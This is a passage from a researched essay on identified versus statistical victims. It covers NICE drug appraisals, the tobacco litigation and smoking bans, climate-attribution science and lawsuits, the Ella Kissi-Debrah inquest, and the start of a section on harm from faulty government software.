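Naci and colleagues (2024) made the same calculation for medicines that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020. They estimated that the drugs had added 3.75 million QALYs for £75.1 billion, and that the NHS could have produced about 5 million QALYs by spending the same money on existing services.

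These totals depend on the £15,000 figure, which is uncertain because Claxton and colleagues measured effects on deaths and had to make assumptions to extend them to quality of life. Companies also pay back part of what the NHS spends on branded medicines, so the true cost of a drug may be lower than the price NICE considers. But the drug in the example would break even only if the NHS needed £120,000 to produce a QALY elsewhere, eight times the estimate.

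NICE rejected the cystic fibrosis drug Orkambi in 2016 at a list price of about £104,000 a year. That sum would buy about seven QALYs elsewhere, but a patient can gain at most one QALY for each year on the drug. Families campaigned for three years, and children with the disease appeared in newspapers and at protests. In 2019, NHS England and the manufacturer agreed a confidential price. The campaign may have pushed the NHS to pay too much or the company to charge less, but outsiders can't tell which without knowing the price.

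### Public preferences when the trade-off is visible

Surveys provide little evidence that the public wants a general exception for known patients. Wiss and colleagues (2017) asked Swedish adults to choose between treating patients with a rare disease and treating patients with an equally severe common one, and 1,270 replied. At equal cost, 42.7% were indifferent, 33.3% favoured the common disease and 23.9% the rare one. Support for the common disease grew when the rare one cost more to treat. Contrary to the rule of rescue, identifying the patient with the rare disease made respondents more willing to favour the patients with the common one. Describing the patients as a proportion instead of a number raised support for the rare disease, in line with Jenni and Loewenstein's results.

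British surveys have also found no general public support for some of the exceptions NICE has made. Linley and Hughes (2013) asked 4,118 adults to divide resources between groups of patients. Respondents supported giving priority to severe diseases but not to rare ones or to treatments at the end of life. Shah and colleagues (2015) surveyed 3,969 people in England and Wales and found no general preference for extending the lives of dying patients over improving health in other ways.

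The Citizens Council reached a different answer from the survey respondents after its members heard evidence and debated the rule over several days. They were voting on whether to allow exceptions at all, which is easier to support than a particular patient's claim against a particular group. Their view also fits the objections in Oregon to a ranking in which capping enough teeth could outweigh saving a life. The surveys asked about patients with equal needs, or about more and less health for similar people. Respondents who reject favouritism in those cases may still refuse to let someone die to pay for minor treatments.

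## How tobacco control put faces to an epidemiological harm

In January 1964, the US Surgeon General's advisory committee reported strong evidence that cigarettes killed people, but most of it consisted of rates. The average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely as a non-smoker to develop lung cancer, and a heavy smoker was at least 20 times as likely. The committee concluded that smoking causes the disease in men, but it could not identify which smokers would die of it.

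Tobacco companies had been preparing for this kind of evidence for ten years. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that their chief executives set up a research committee in 1954 on the advice of John W. Hill, the head of a public relations company, who told them they could spread more doubt by funding science than by shunning it. When smokers sued, the companies argued that statistics prove nothing about any one smoker, since some smokers live to 90 and some people who never smoke get lung cancer. They also argued that smokers choose to smoke.

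The first answer ignores how large the risk is. If smoking multiplies a risk by r, the share of smokers' cases that is due to smoking, called the attributable fraction, is

(r − 1) ÷ r,

which is 90% when r is 10. Of 100 smokers with lung cancer, about ten would have developed it anyway. Nobody can pick out those ten, but each of the 100 can say that cigarettes were very probably the cause.

Both answers nevertheless worked well in court. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* dates the first American personal injury suit over smoking to 1954 and notes that the industry boasted for over 40 years that it had never lost a case. Rose Cipollone's family came closest to beating it. She had smoked for about four decades and died of lung cancer in 1984. Four years later, a New Jersey jury that knew her name and life story awarded her husband $400,000 but held her 80% responsible. An appeal court then overturned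 the award.

South Korea's Supreme Court accepted versions of both answers as late as 2014. *Epidemiological evidence in law* criticises the court's finding that cigarettes needed no further warning because the risks were widely known. Many long-term smokers start as children, who may not understand the danger, and addiction limits their freedom to choose by the time they do.

### Victims who had not chosen to smoke

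The argument about choice fails when the victim is a non-smoker breathing other people's smoke. The argument about statistics is harder to dismiss, and in one respect stronger. *Associations between respiratory illnesses and secondhand smoke exposure in flight attendants* puts the increase in lung cancer risk from secondhand smoke at 20–30%. By the formula above, secondhand smoke would then account for only 17–23% of lung cancers among exposed non-smokers, compared with 90% for smokers.

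But the companies could no longer blame the patient's own smoking. Most campaigners also wanted clean air rather than damages, and a city council can ban smoking in restaurants without identifying which waitress would otherwise have died.

Campaigners began asking for limits on smoking in public places before anyone had good evidence that secondhand smoke was deadly. In 1971, Clara Gouin founded the Group Against Smokers' Pollution in Maryland, and similar groups soon formed elsewhere. Their members complained of stinging eyes, asthma and unwanted smoke. By 1975, Minnesota had restricted smoking in most public places. A 1978 opinion study for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, called the concern about non-smokers "the most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry". No individual victim was well known at the time.

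### Hirayama's study of smokers' wives

In 1981, the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama provided evidence of deaths from secondhand smoke. He had followed 91,540 non-smoking wives aged 40 or over for 14 years and compared their lung cancer death rates according to how much their husbands smoked. The rate was 8.7 per 100,000 a year among women whose husbands had never smoked. It was 14.0, or 1.6 times as high, if the husband was a former smoker or smoked up to 19 cigarettes a day, and 18.1, or 2.1 times as high, if he smoked 20 or more.

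The wives' risk of dying from lung cancer rose steadily with their husbands' smoking, which was evidence that smoke was the cause. Hirayama found no such pattern in the wives' deaths from stomach cancer or heart disease, though one might have appeared if smokers' households were simply poorer or less healthy. But he had only 174 lung cancer deaths, and a husband's habit is a rough measure of the smoke his wife breathes. Some of the wives may also have smoked secretly, and smokers' wives were probably more likely to do so. Later research found a smaller increase in risk than his figures suggest.

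The Tobacco Institute publicised a claim that he had made a statistical error, although internal documents later showed that some scientists advising the industry thought he was right. Two other studies appeared the same year, one from Greece and one from the United States. According to *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, both found a higher risk, but the American result was not statistically significant.

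The industry could also use small studies to suggest there was no danger. *Passive smoking* (Peto and Doll, 1986) described a British study that put the relative risk at about 1.1 but included only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer. The margin of error ran from 0.5 to 2.4, so the result was compatible with anything from a halving of the risk to more than a doubling. *The Times* reported the study under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger" and said it involved over 12,000 people. The industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council quickly used the article.

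In December 1986, Surgeon General C. Everett Koop concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. He also found that separating smokers from non-smokers in the same air space reduces exposure but does not eliminate it, which undermined the case for no-smoking sections, the usual compromise in restaurants and aircraft. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed a national rule on workplace smoking in 1994. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* reports that R.J. Reynolds designed a study specifically to oppose the rule. The study compared smoke at home with smoke at work, but most of its "smoking workplaces" already restricted smoking. The agency withdrew its proposal in 2001, leaving the matter to states and cities.

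### Norma Broin and the flight attendants

*Legacy health effects among never smokers exposed to occupational secondhand smoke* cites a 1986 finding by the National Academy of Sciences that full-time flight attendants breathed as much smoke as someone living with a pack-a-day smoker. Crew members, health organisations and others had campaigned for decades before Congress voted in 1987 to ban smoking on flights of up to two hours. The ban took effect in April 1988, and Congress extended it to nearly all domestic flights from February 1990.

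Norma Broin, an American Airlines flight attendant who had never smoked, learned in 1989, at age 32, that she had lung cancer. In 1991, she became the lead plaintiff in *Broin v. Philip Morris*, a class action on behalf of up to 60,000 non-smoking flight attendants. Smoking had already been banned on domestic flights for more than a year when she sued, though she is sometimes credited with clearing smoke from aircraft.

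The companies settled in October 1997, during the trial. They agreed to pay $300 million for a research foundation and to support a ban on smoking on international flights, many of which were already smoke-free. The attendants received no money but could still sue individually. The companies would then bear the burden of proof on whether secondhand smoke can cause lung cancer and certain other diseases. Each attendant still had to prove that smoke had caused her own illness. The companies won most of the cases that went to trial, so disputing the cause of individual illnesses continued to protect them, even against blameless plaintiffs.

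### Heather Crowe's campaign in Ontario

Heather Crowe had never smoked, but she had worked for about 40 years in Ottawa restaurants where, she said, "the air was blue with cigarette smoke". In 2002, at 56, she learned she had lung cancer. She spent much of her remaining life lobbying politicians across Canada and appearing in Health Canada advertisements. She told audiences she wanted to be the last person to die from secondhand smoke at work.

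Ontario's workplace insurance board accepted her claim that her cancer was a work injury. The decision set a precedent because the board attributed one woman's cancer to smoke, which the industry said nobody could do. No medical test could have confirmed the cause, but she had no history of smoking that could explain the cancer instead, and her unusually long exposure supported the claim.

The Ontario legislature passed the Smoke-Free Ontario Act in June 2005, about three years after her diagnosis, and it took effect on 31 May 2006, nine days after her death. Stan Shatenstein's tribute to her in *News analysis* (Simpson, 2009) mistakenly says she died just before the Act passed. It also says she was instrumental in developing the Act. She may well have helped, but the city of Ottawa had banned smoking in restaurants and bars in 2001, before she knew she was ill, and the party that introduced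 the provincial law had promised one in its 2003 election campaign.

### Smokers' testimony in "Tips From Former Smokers"

Advertisements featuring smokers inevitably raise the question of whether they chose the risk, but blame matters less when the aim is to persuade other smokers to quit. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) launched "Tips From Former Smokers" in March 2012. Its best-known participant was Terrie Hall, who had lost her larynx to cancer. *What will happen to CDC's successful Tips from Former Smokers media campaign* (2025) describes how she insisted on a last filming session in hospital, a few days before she died, so that young people could see what smoking does. Every advertisement also offered free help through a telephone quitline.

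In the main evaluation, *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020) matched 35,275 survey responses from 9,653 smokers with the amount of campaign advertising on television in their area over the previous three months. They used differences in the amount of advertising to estimate that 32.5% of smokers would try to quit in a given quarter without the campaign, and that an average dose, about 12 showings per person, raised that by 3.9 percentage points.

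Multiplying this effect by the number of American smokers and the time the campaign was on air gave 16.4 million extra quit attempts between 2012 and 2018. In the four years with usable data, 7.2% of attempts lasted six months. After an allowance for a further 15.3% to relapse,

16.4 million × 0.072 × 0.847 ≈ 1.0 million sustained quits.

The total of 1,005,419 is less precise than it looks because it depends on smokers' own reports and on relapse rates from other studies. An "attempt" could last a single day, and the same smoker could make several over the seven years. Murphy-Hoefer and her colleagues worked for the CDC, which ran the campaign, or for a research institute that evaluated it. *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign* (Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues, 2019) found a similar association in a separate national survey. Stronger evidence comes from 2013,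 when the CDC randomly selected 67 of 190 media markets for extra advertising. McAfee and colleagues reported that about 39% of smokers in those markets tried to quit, compared with 35% elsewhere.

On these estimates, the campaign was very cheap for the health benefits it produced. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of the first federally funded antismoking campaign* divided the $48 million cost of the 2012 advertisements by their estimated benefits to get $480 per quitter, $393 per year of life saved and $268 per QALY. The last figure is less than a hundredth of what NICE will normally pay for a QALY, although it excludes costs such as counselling. For 2012 to 2018, Shrestha, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Cost Effectiveness of the Tips From Former Smokers (R) Campaign*, estimated that the campaign prevented 129,100 early deaths and saved the health system $7.3 billion. The campaign could not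 save Hall, and nobody can identify the people it is estimated to have saved, because any one of them might have quit anyway or never fallen ill.

None of these studies compared testimony with equally frequent advertisements that gave only figures and the quitline number, so they show that the campaign as a whole worked but not how much of its effect came from the people in it.

The CDC's Office on Smoking and Health, which ran the campaign, lost nearly all its staff in April 2025, and the national advertisements went off the air around September. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026) reports that calls to quitlines covering 19 states, Guam and Washington, D.C. were 25% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Calls fell by about 45% in Texas and 18% in New York. The drop suggests that the advertisements had been prompting calls, but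 CBS News' *The quit‑smoking ads that helped millions are ending* had already reported that some states were cutting quitline services, which could also have reduced calls.

Victims' testimony and good evaluations did not protect the programme. By July 2026, the CDC had offered states $40 million to show old advertisements, down from the usual $65 million. The Los Angeles Times' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026) reports that in August the office had a $246 million budget from Congress and no working staff.

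### Taxes, documents and lawsuits without named smokers

Adult smoking in the United States fell from 42% in the mid-1960s to 9% in 2025, according to Goodwin (2026) in *New Article Examines Federal Cuts to Anti-Tobacco Programs*. It had already fallen to about 33% by 1980, before Hirayama published, and to 18% by 2012, when Tips began. By the campaign's own figures, most of the later decline also had other causes. *Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign on Population-Level Smoking Cessation* credits it with 522,000 sustained quits from 2012 to 2015, about a tenth of the drop in the number of smokers over that period, from 43.5 million to 37.8 million.

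Taxes are one rival explanation for the decline in smoking. In rich countries, economists usually estimate that a 10% rise in price cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%, and in 2009 the US federal tax rose from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack. Falling prevalence by itself also helped smoking bans pass, because each year fewer voters smoked and more found smoke unpleasant. The bans then encouraged more people to quit, so they were both a cause and a result of the decline.

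Internal documents also weakened the companies' position. A paralegal copied thousands of pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and the copies reached newspapers and researchers in 1994. A Minnesota lawsuit begun that year eventually made millions more pages public. The documents showed that companies had concealed what they knew about the harm and addictiveness of cigarettes, which made it harder to argue that smokers had made an informed choice.

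The lawsuits that cost the American tobacco industry most did not need to name individual smokers. Mississippi sued in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating smoking-related disease, and other states followed. If cigarettes caused 900 of 1,000 lung cancer cases among smokers whose treatment a state had paid for, the state could seek 90% of the bill without identifying which 900. The companies also could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke. PhillyVoice's *The playbook that lowered smoking rates* (2026) describes the resulting 1998 settlement between 52 state and territorial attorneys general and the four largest companies as one of the biggest turning points. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and immediately raised prices by 45 cents a pack, so the settlement also worked like a tax.

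Aggregate claims don't always succeed. *A Legal and Epidemiological Consideration of the Causal Relationship* explains that South Korea's national health insurer sought about 50 billion won for treating 3,500 long-term smokers. A Seoul court dismissed the claim in 2020. All ten Canadian provinces also sued, together seeking more than C$500 billion, according to *Perspective on Cancer Control*. A 2025 settlement gave the provinces and territories about C$24 billion and set aside about C$4 billion for Quebec smokers who had won a class action.

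Individual plaintiffs eventually won too, and one jury tried to account for victims who never sued. In 2002, Los Angeles jurors estimated that only one in 28,000 Californians harmed by tobacco ever sues. They multiplied a typical $1 million award by 28,000 and ordered Philip Morris to pay Betty Bullock $28 billion in punitive damages. A judge cut this to $28 million.

The dates of the smoking bans give the clearest test of whether named victims produced them.

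| Rule | In force | Victims its supporters could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in public places, Minnesota | 1975 | Non-smokers bothered by smoke |
| US flights of up to two hours | 1988 | Cabin crew and passengers |
| Nearly all US domestic flights | 1990 | Cabin crew and passengers (Broin had not yet sued) |
| Ottawa restaurants and bars | 2001 | Staff and customers (Crowe did not yet have a diagnosis) |
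| All indoor workplaces, Ireland | 2004 | Workers |
| Workplaces and public places, Ontario | 2006 | Workers, including Crowe |

A single history can rule out a cause that came after its supposed effect, as with Broin and the domestic flight ban, but it cannot show what would have happened in Ontario without Crowe. Comparisons with other places help a little. Schmidt (2007), in *A Change in the Air*, explains that Ireland, the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, did so to protect workers. New Zealand's ban took effect later in the same year as Ireland's. Officials there had a publicity campaign about bar workers as a group and an estimate of 100 deaths a year from smoke at work, cited in *One year of smokefree bars and restaurants in New Zealand*. In Britain, the entertainer Roy Castle, a non-smoker who blamed his lung cancer on smoky jazz clubs, died in 1994, but England's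 ban did not take effect until 2007.

These cases suggest that legislators needed a famous victim less than they needed a group of people who had not chosen the risk. Waitresses and flight attendants formed such a group even when the public knew none of their names. Crowe may still have sped up Ontario's law or kept exemptions out of it. Even a few months would matter to people working in smoky rooms, but comparing a few countries, each with its own politics and tobacco lobby, is too crude a method to detect a difference that small.

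## Named plaintiffs and the attribution of climate damage

Epidemiologists worked out how much lung cancer smoking causes by comparing smokers with non-smokers. Climate scientists have no unwarmed Earth to compare with ours, so they estimate how often a heatwave or flood would have happened without greenhouse gas emissions. Lawyers now use these estimates to connect damage to its causes. But the estimates describe events and populations, while a court usually has to decide what caused one person's injury.

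### From two probabilities to an attributable fraction

Scientists call this work extreme-event attribution. They first define the event by choosing an area, a period and a temperature. They then estimate the probability of weather at least that hot in today's climate, P1, and in a climate without human-caused warming, P0. One way is to run climate models with and without the extra greenhouse gases and count how often the event occurs in each. Another is to work out from past records how the chance of such heat changes as the planet's average temperature rises. The share of the event's probability that is due to warming is

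attributable fraction = 1 − P0 ÷ P1.

Suppose a heatwave used to occur once in 100 years and now occurs once in 25. P0 is 0.01 and P1 is 0.04, so the fraction is 1 − 0.01 ÷ 0.04, or 0.75. A century of today's climate would bring four such heatwaves on average instead of one. The formula is the same as the one for smokers.

Many civil courts ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. The attributable fraction exceeds 0.5 only if warming has more than doubled the event's probability, so a small difference can decide a case. If warming made a flood 1.9 times as likely, the fraction is 0.47 and the claim fails. At 2.1 times, it is 0.52 and the claim can succeed. *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability* (Callahan and Mankin, 2025) describes an alternative in which those who contributed to the warming together pay the attributable fraction of the damage.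 If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, they would owe two-thirds. Callahan and Mankin warn that courts may prefer the traditional test.

Even a fraction well above 0.5 does not identify a victim. Suppose that 200 people die in a city in an ordinary week, that 300 die in a week of extreme heat, and that the heatwave's fraction is 0.75. The heat killed about 100 people, but if most of them died of heart or lung failure, doctors may be unable to tell them from the other 200. For any one of the 300, the chance that warming was responsible is 1/3 × 0.75, or 25%. Warming would account for 75 of the deaths on average, yet all 300 families would lose under the "more likely than not" test. A family whose relative clearly died of overheating would have a better case, because the chance that warming was responsible would then be 75%.

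This example compares the heatwave with ordinary weather, but a cooler climate might have produced a milder heatwave that killed fewer people. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that warming made the June 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States 3.1°C hotter, with a range of 1.4 to 5.1°C. Its central estimate is that warming also made the heatwave more than 10,000 times as likely, with a lower bound of seven times. The range is wide because the event was so rare. This uncertainty would make little difference to a court using the 0.5 threshold, since even a sevenfold increase gives a fraction of 0.86.

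### 50,000 estimated heat deaths in one summer

Researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine estimate heat deaths directly from temperatures. They use past data on how mortality rises with heat to calculate how many people the recorded temperatures would kill. They then repeat the calculation with human-caused warming removed and attribute the difference to climate change.

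| Period | Places in Europe | Estimated heat deaths | Share due to climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June to 2 July 2025 | 12 cities | 2,300 | 65% |
| June to August 2025 | 854 urban areas | 24,400 | 68% |
| June to August 2026 | 854 urban areas | 50,391 | 65% |

The researchers describe the study behind the first row as the first rapid study of its kind. The Grantham Institute's *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025) estimates that climate change caused 16,469 deaths over the whole summer of 2025, with an interval of 15,013 to 17,864. The figures for 2026 in The Indian Express' *For Europe, a summer of record heat and 50,000 estimated deaths* (2026) imply nearly 33,000.

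All of these death counts are projections, because most countries take months to publish mortality data. UA.News' *Over 50,000 heat-related deaths estimated in European cities* (2026) reports that the team's estimates for heatwaves in England and Wales in May and June 2026 were close to later official figures. This match is good evidence for the totals, but it doesn't test the share due to climate change, since nobody can observe the same summer without warming.

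Friederike Otto, one of the researchers, said in Eos' *Climate Change May Have Killed 16,469 People in Europe This Summer* (2025) that the numbers "represent real people". Modern Ghana's *Climate change linked to 16,500 heat deaths in European cities this summer* names two people who died that summer. Manuel Ariza Serrano, a 77-year-old former councillor, collapsed on a walk in Spain, and Brahim Ait El Hajjam, a 47-year-old father of four, died while laying concrete near Bologna. Journalists could name these two partly because their deaths were unusual. Both died outdoors, whereas most victims die in homes and hospitals, and death certificates rarely mention heat. More than 85% of the estimated victims were 65 or older.

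The strength of the evidence also varies by place. Before the climate warmed, northern Europe was seldom hot enough to harm people, so the researchers attribute almost all of its heat deaths to climate change. A family there could more easily show that climate change "more likely than not" caused a relative's death, although far more people die of heat in the south.

### Tracing heat to individual companies

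Showing that warming caused a harm doesn't show that any particular company did. Quilcaille and colleagues tried to link 213 heatwaves to 180 "carbon majors", the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement, which include companies such as ExxonMobil and states such as the former Soviet Union. They used a simplified climate model to estimate how much warming each producer's emissions had caused. Together, the 180 accounted for 0.67°C of the roughly 1.30°C of warming by 2023, and the 14 largest accounted for about half of that 0.67°C.

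They also calculated that the emissions of even the smallest producer, the coal company Elgaugol, had made 16 of the heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than in 1850–1900. These heatwaves had almost no chance of occurring in the earlier climate, so a tiny amount of warming could multiply that chance enormously and still leave it very small. If Elgaugol had never mined any coal, everyone else's emissions would have produced nearly the same heat. Scientific American adds that estimates for individual producers are often very uncertain because the most extreme heatwaves are so rare.

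Callahan and Mankin asked what would have happened "but for" one company's emissions, which is the form of question courts prefer. They removed each company's emissions from a climate model, estimated how much cooler the five hottest days of the year would have been in each region, and used past economic data to convert the difference into income. Their average estimate is that Chevron's emissions cost the world $1.98 trillion from 1991 to 2020, with a range of $791 billion to $3.6 trillion.

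Divided equally among the world's population in those years, that average comes to about $300 per person, or $10 a year. The harm is spread thinly, like the $20 billing charge, but unevenly. The combined emissions of the five largest companies cut annual income per person by more than 1% across South America, Africa and South-East Asia, and by much less in Europe and the United States.

This approach suits financial losses better than deaths. A slightly hotter day can cost a region slightly more money, so each company can be responsible for part of the loss. But a person either dies or survives, and it would be hard to prove that someone would have lived if the day had been slightly cooler. In the study by Quilcaille and colleagues, no producer added more than 0.18°C to any of the heatwaves.

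Both studies also depend on choices that science can't settle. They assign producers the emissions from burning their products, although drivers and power companies burned most of the fuel and benefited from it. The estimated losses also depend on the start date. Callahan and Mankin calculate that a company responsible for 5% of emissions since 1850 caused $4.2 trillion in losses from heat, but only $2.5 trillion if the count begins in 1990, by which time scientists broadly agreed about warming. Some of the regions that lost most also have the least evidence about particular events. Only nine of the 226 heatwaves in the database that Quilcaille and colleagues used were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean.

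Callahan and Mankin conclude that the scientific case for climate liability is "closed". That is reasonable as a claim that large producers have caused economic losses, but too strong as a claim that they caused a particular person's death.

### Who counted as a victim in five climate cases

Courts have disagreed about whether an individual must suffer a distinct injury before anyone can challenge a harm that affects everybody.

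| Case | Who claimed to be harmed | Result | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* | An association of older women and four individuals | The association won, but the individuals did not qualify as victims | Council of Europe still supervising Switzerland |
| *Lliuya v. RWE* | A Peruvian homeowner | Lost on the facts, though the court accepted liability in principle | Closed since May 2025 |
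| *Held v. Montana* | 16 children and young adults | Won | Final since December 2024 |
| *Juliana v. United States* | 21 children and young adults | Dismissed before trial | Closed since March 2025 |
| *Leon v. Exxon Mobil* | The daughter of a woman who died in the 2021 heatwave | Claim survived a motion to dismiss | Pending against two corporate groups |

In the Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in April 2024 that weak climate policy had breached the right to private and family life. According to TRT World's *Europe's top court condemns Switzerland in landmark climate ruling*, the association that brought the case had 2,500 members with an average age of 73. Older women are at particular risk in heatwaves, but the court did not recognise the four individual women as victims because they had not shown the required intense exposure and pressing need for protection. It feared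 that a looser test would let almost anyone sue over a general policy. It did allow the association to sue on behalf of people at risk, without showing that any of its members would qualify alone.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya's case shows that a named plaintiff may face only a statistical harm. He feared that a glacial lake would flood his house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, and in 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of protection, which matched the company's estimated share of historical emissions. Because he asked for only a share, he didn't have to prove that RWE had caused more than half of the danger. A German appeal court dismissed the claim because it found only about a 1% chance that a flood would reach his house within 30 years. The court looked at the risk to one property, although a flood from the lake could endanger thousands of his neighbours. The court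 also accepted that a large emitter can be liable in principle, which may help a plaintiff who faces a more likely loss.

The young plaintiffs in Montana relied on a state constitution that guarantees a "clean and healthful environment". Montana argued that its emissions were too small to matter globally, but its supreme court upheld the plaintiffs' victory and struck down a law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases in environmental reviews. Legislators rewrote the review law the next year. In *Juliana*, a federal appeals court accepted in 2020 that some of the plaintiffs had suffered real injuries, but it dismissed the case because it thought judges had no power to order and supervise the national energy plan the plaintiffs wanted.

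### A single death in Seattle

Juliana Leon's case is the most direct attempt to connect a named victim with fossil fuel companies. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Leon, 65, was found unresponsive in her car in Seattle on 28 June 2021, when the temperature reached 108°F (42°C). Many heat deaths look like ordinary heart failure, but her body temperature was 110°F (43°C) by the time she died, which left little doubt about the immediate cause.

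Her daughter Misti sued several oil companies in May 2025. She claims that they concealed the dangers of their products and so delayed action on climate change that could have saved her mother. With this claim, she does not have to show that one company's emissions made the fatal difference, but she must show what governments and consumers would have done if the companies had been honest.

The companies asked a Washington State court to dismiss the case. The judge refused in July 2026, calling it a case "about a single individual" and one weather event, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Leon v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. The judge was "skeptical" that the daughter could prove causation but allowed her to try. In August the court clarified that the question was whether the heatwave would have "occurred as it did", rather than whether any heatwave would have occurred. This fits the scientific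 evidence, which suggests that the same weather would have been several degrees cooler without climate change.

In September she agreed to drop her claims against BP, Chevron, Phillips 66 and Shell, leaving ExxonMobil and the fuel distributor TransMontaigne. The defendants had already said they would ask an appeal court to review the July decision. In November, that court refused an early review in a similar case brought by two Native American tribes (Adlin, 2026, *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case*).

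The judge's reasoning supports the objection that named plaintiffs narrow a general harm. The case survived partly because its claim was so limited. Cities have sued over the continuing effects of climate change, but the judge wrote that this claim seeks "damages for her death and nothing else", in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The First Wrongful Death Suit Against Big Oil*. A victory would compensate one family, but it would not directly help the other victims of a heatwave that killed more than 1,000 people, or require anyone to cut emissions. Lawyers looking for similar cases would also have reason to prefer victims like Leon, whose cause of death was clear, to the larger number whose hearts failed at home.

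Hart's polar bear experiment raises a related worry that attention to one victim can weaken support for a general policy. But a lawsuit can affect more people than the plaintiff. A successful claim would set a precedent for other families, and the threat of many such claims could change how companies behave. Even an unsuccessful claim may force companies to disclose documents, and such disclosures mattered a great deal in the tobacco cases.

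### The inquest on Ella Kissi-Debrah

An inquest in London attributed a child's death to pollution without requiring any company to pay. Ella Kissi-Debrah lived near the South Circular Road, one of the city's busiest, and died of an asthma attack in February 2013, aged nine. The first inquest, in 2014, did not consider air pollution. Her mother, Rosamund, campaigned for a second inquest, and the High Court ordered one after Stephen Holgate, an asthma specialist, compared Ella's illness with readings from nearby pollution monitors.

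Ella had gone into hospital nearly 30 times in about three years, so Holgate could look for a pattern in her attacks. He found that they tended to follow rises in pollution. This kind of comparison is impossible for someone who dies in a single heatwave. In December 2020, the coroner, Philip Barlow, concluded that Ella had died of asthma and that excessive air pollution had contributed. She is believed to be the first person in Britain whose death certificate lists air pollution as a cause.

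Barlow also had an easier legal question to answer than the judge in Seattle. An English coroner asks whether something probably made more than a trivial contribution to a death, and doesn't have to divide responsibility between thousands of drivers and several public authorities. The inquest could also look beyond Ella's case, because coroners must report risks that could kill other people. In April 2021 Barlow recommended legally binding limits on fine particles based on World Health Organization guidelines.

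The Environment Act became law seven months later and required the government to set a target for fine particles. Ministers had already put that duty in a bill in January 2020, before the second inquest into Ella's death, so the inquest's findings did not prompt it. Regulations in 2023 set a limit of 10 micrograms per cubic metre for England, to be met by the end of 2040. That was the World Health Organization's guideline when Barlow wrote his report, but the organization had since halved it. A stronger bill, which campaigners call Ella's Law, would have made clean air a human right. It passed the House of Lords in 2022 but not the Commons.

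The case came too late to be the origin of the main legal duty, though it may have affected the target or how seriously officials took it. It also changed what Ella's family could say about her death. In 2024, the government settled her mother's claim for compensation and expressed regret, without admitting liability.

### Measured effects on opinion and policy

Little direct evidence shows that attribution statements change public opinion. In a 2025 survey of more than 70,000 people in 68 countries, Cologna and colleagues found that people who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more supportive of climate policies. Exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not by itself predict support. This fits the idea that people need to connect an event with its cause before it affects their politics. But people who already favour climate policy may be more inclined to make that connection,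 and the survey did not test whether a scientist's estimate changed anyone's mind.

Investors respond to lawsuits. A 2024 study by Sato and colleagues examined 108 climate cases against listed companies. The share prices of the largest fossil fuel and cement producers fell an average of 0.57% relative to expectations after a new case and 1.50% after an unfavourable judgement. These falls measure what shareholders expect to lose, and they may not lead a company to emit less.

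Evidence about government policy comes mostly from individual countries. In Swissinfo's *「政治・財政上の制約は、履行を怠る言い訳にならない」 世界で増える気候訴訟の影響力は*, Christina Voigt, a law professor at the University of Oslo, cites the Dutch government's decision to phase out coal power after it lost a case brought by the Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group. Voigt also says that court rulings have so far had no effect on UN climate negotiations. She is well placed to judge because she is one of Norway's negotiators, but this is only her impression.

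Switzerland has revised some of its climate laws since the Strasbourg judgement, but *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes a pattern of resistance. On 30 September 2026, the government refused to create an independent climate council, which the Council of Europe had invited it to consider. In December, the Council of Europe asked Switzerland to clarify its plans and scheduled another review for December 2027 at the latest, according to RFJ's *"Aînées pour le climat": la Suisse rappelée à l'ordre* (2026). The association won the right to a better policy, but the Council of Europe cannot easily make Switzerland adopt one.

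Mother Jones' *Big Oil Is Getting Sued for Heat Deaths* (2026) counts nearly 40 pending climate cases against oil companies in the United States. The Supreme Court agreed to consider one of them, a claim by the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, for the cost of adapting to heat, fires and floods, and its decision could affect many of the others. The industry has begun to challenge attribution science itself. The lawsuits have also prompted five states (Utah, Iowa, Tennessee, Oklahoma and Louisiana) to pass laws recently that shield fossil fuel companies from suits over greenhouse gas emissions. If these laws stand, better attribution may not help victims in those states, because a court could dismiss a claim before hearing evidence about what caused the death.

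## Why victims of automated government systems were recognised late

In the four best-documented cases of harm from faulty government software, officials took between two and 20 years after the first known warnings to admit that anything was wrong, even though the victims were identified from the beginning. An agency already had their names and case files and had demanded a particular sum from each of them. Their harm therefore seemed easier to prove than a death in a heatwave, which families often struggle to show was caused by warming.

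### Noticing, blaming and claiming

Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the path from an injury to a legal dispute into three steps. Naming is recognising that an experience has been harmful, blaming is holding someone else responsible for it, and claiming is asking them for a remedy. Their example is a shipyard worker who takes it for granted that ten years of installing insulation will leave him short of breath. Before he can ask for compensation, he has to see his condition as a disease and hold his employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible.

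Most injured people never make a claim, and those who blame themselves are especially unlikely to. The number of claims is therefore a poor guide to the number of injuries.

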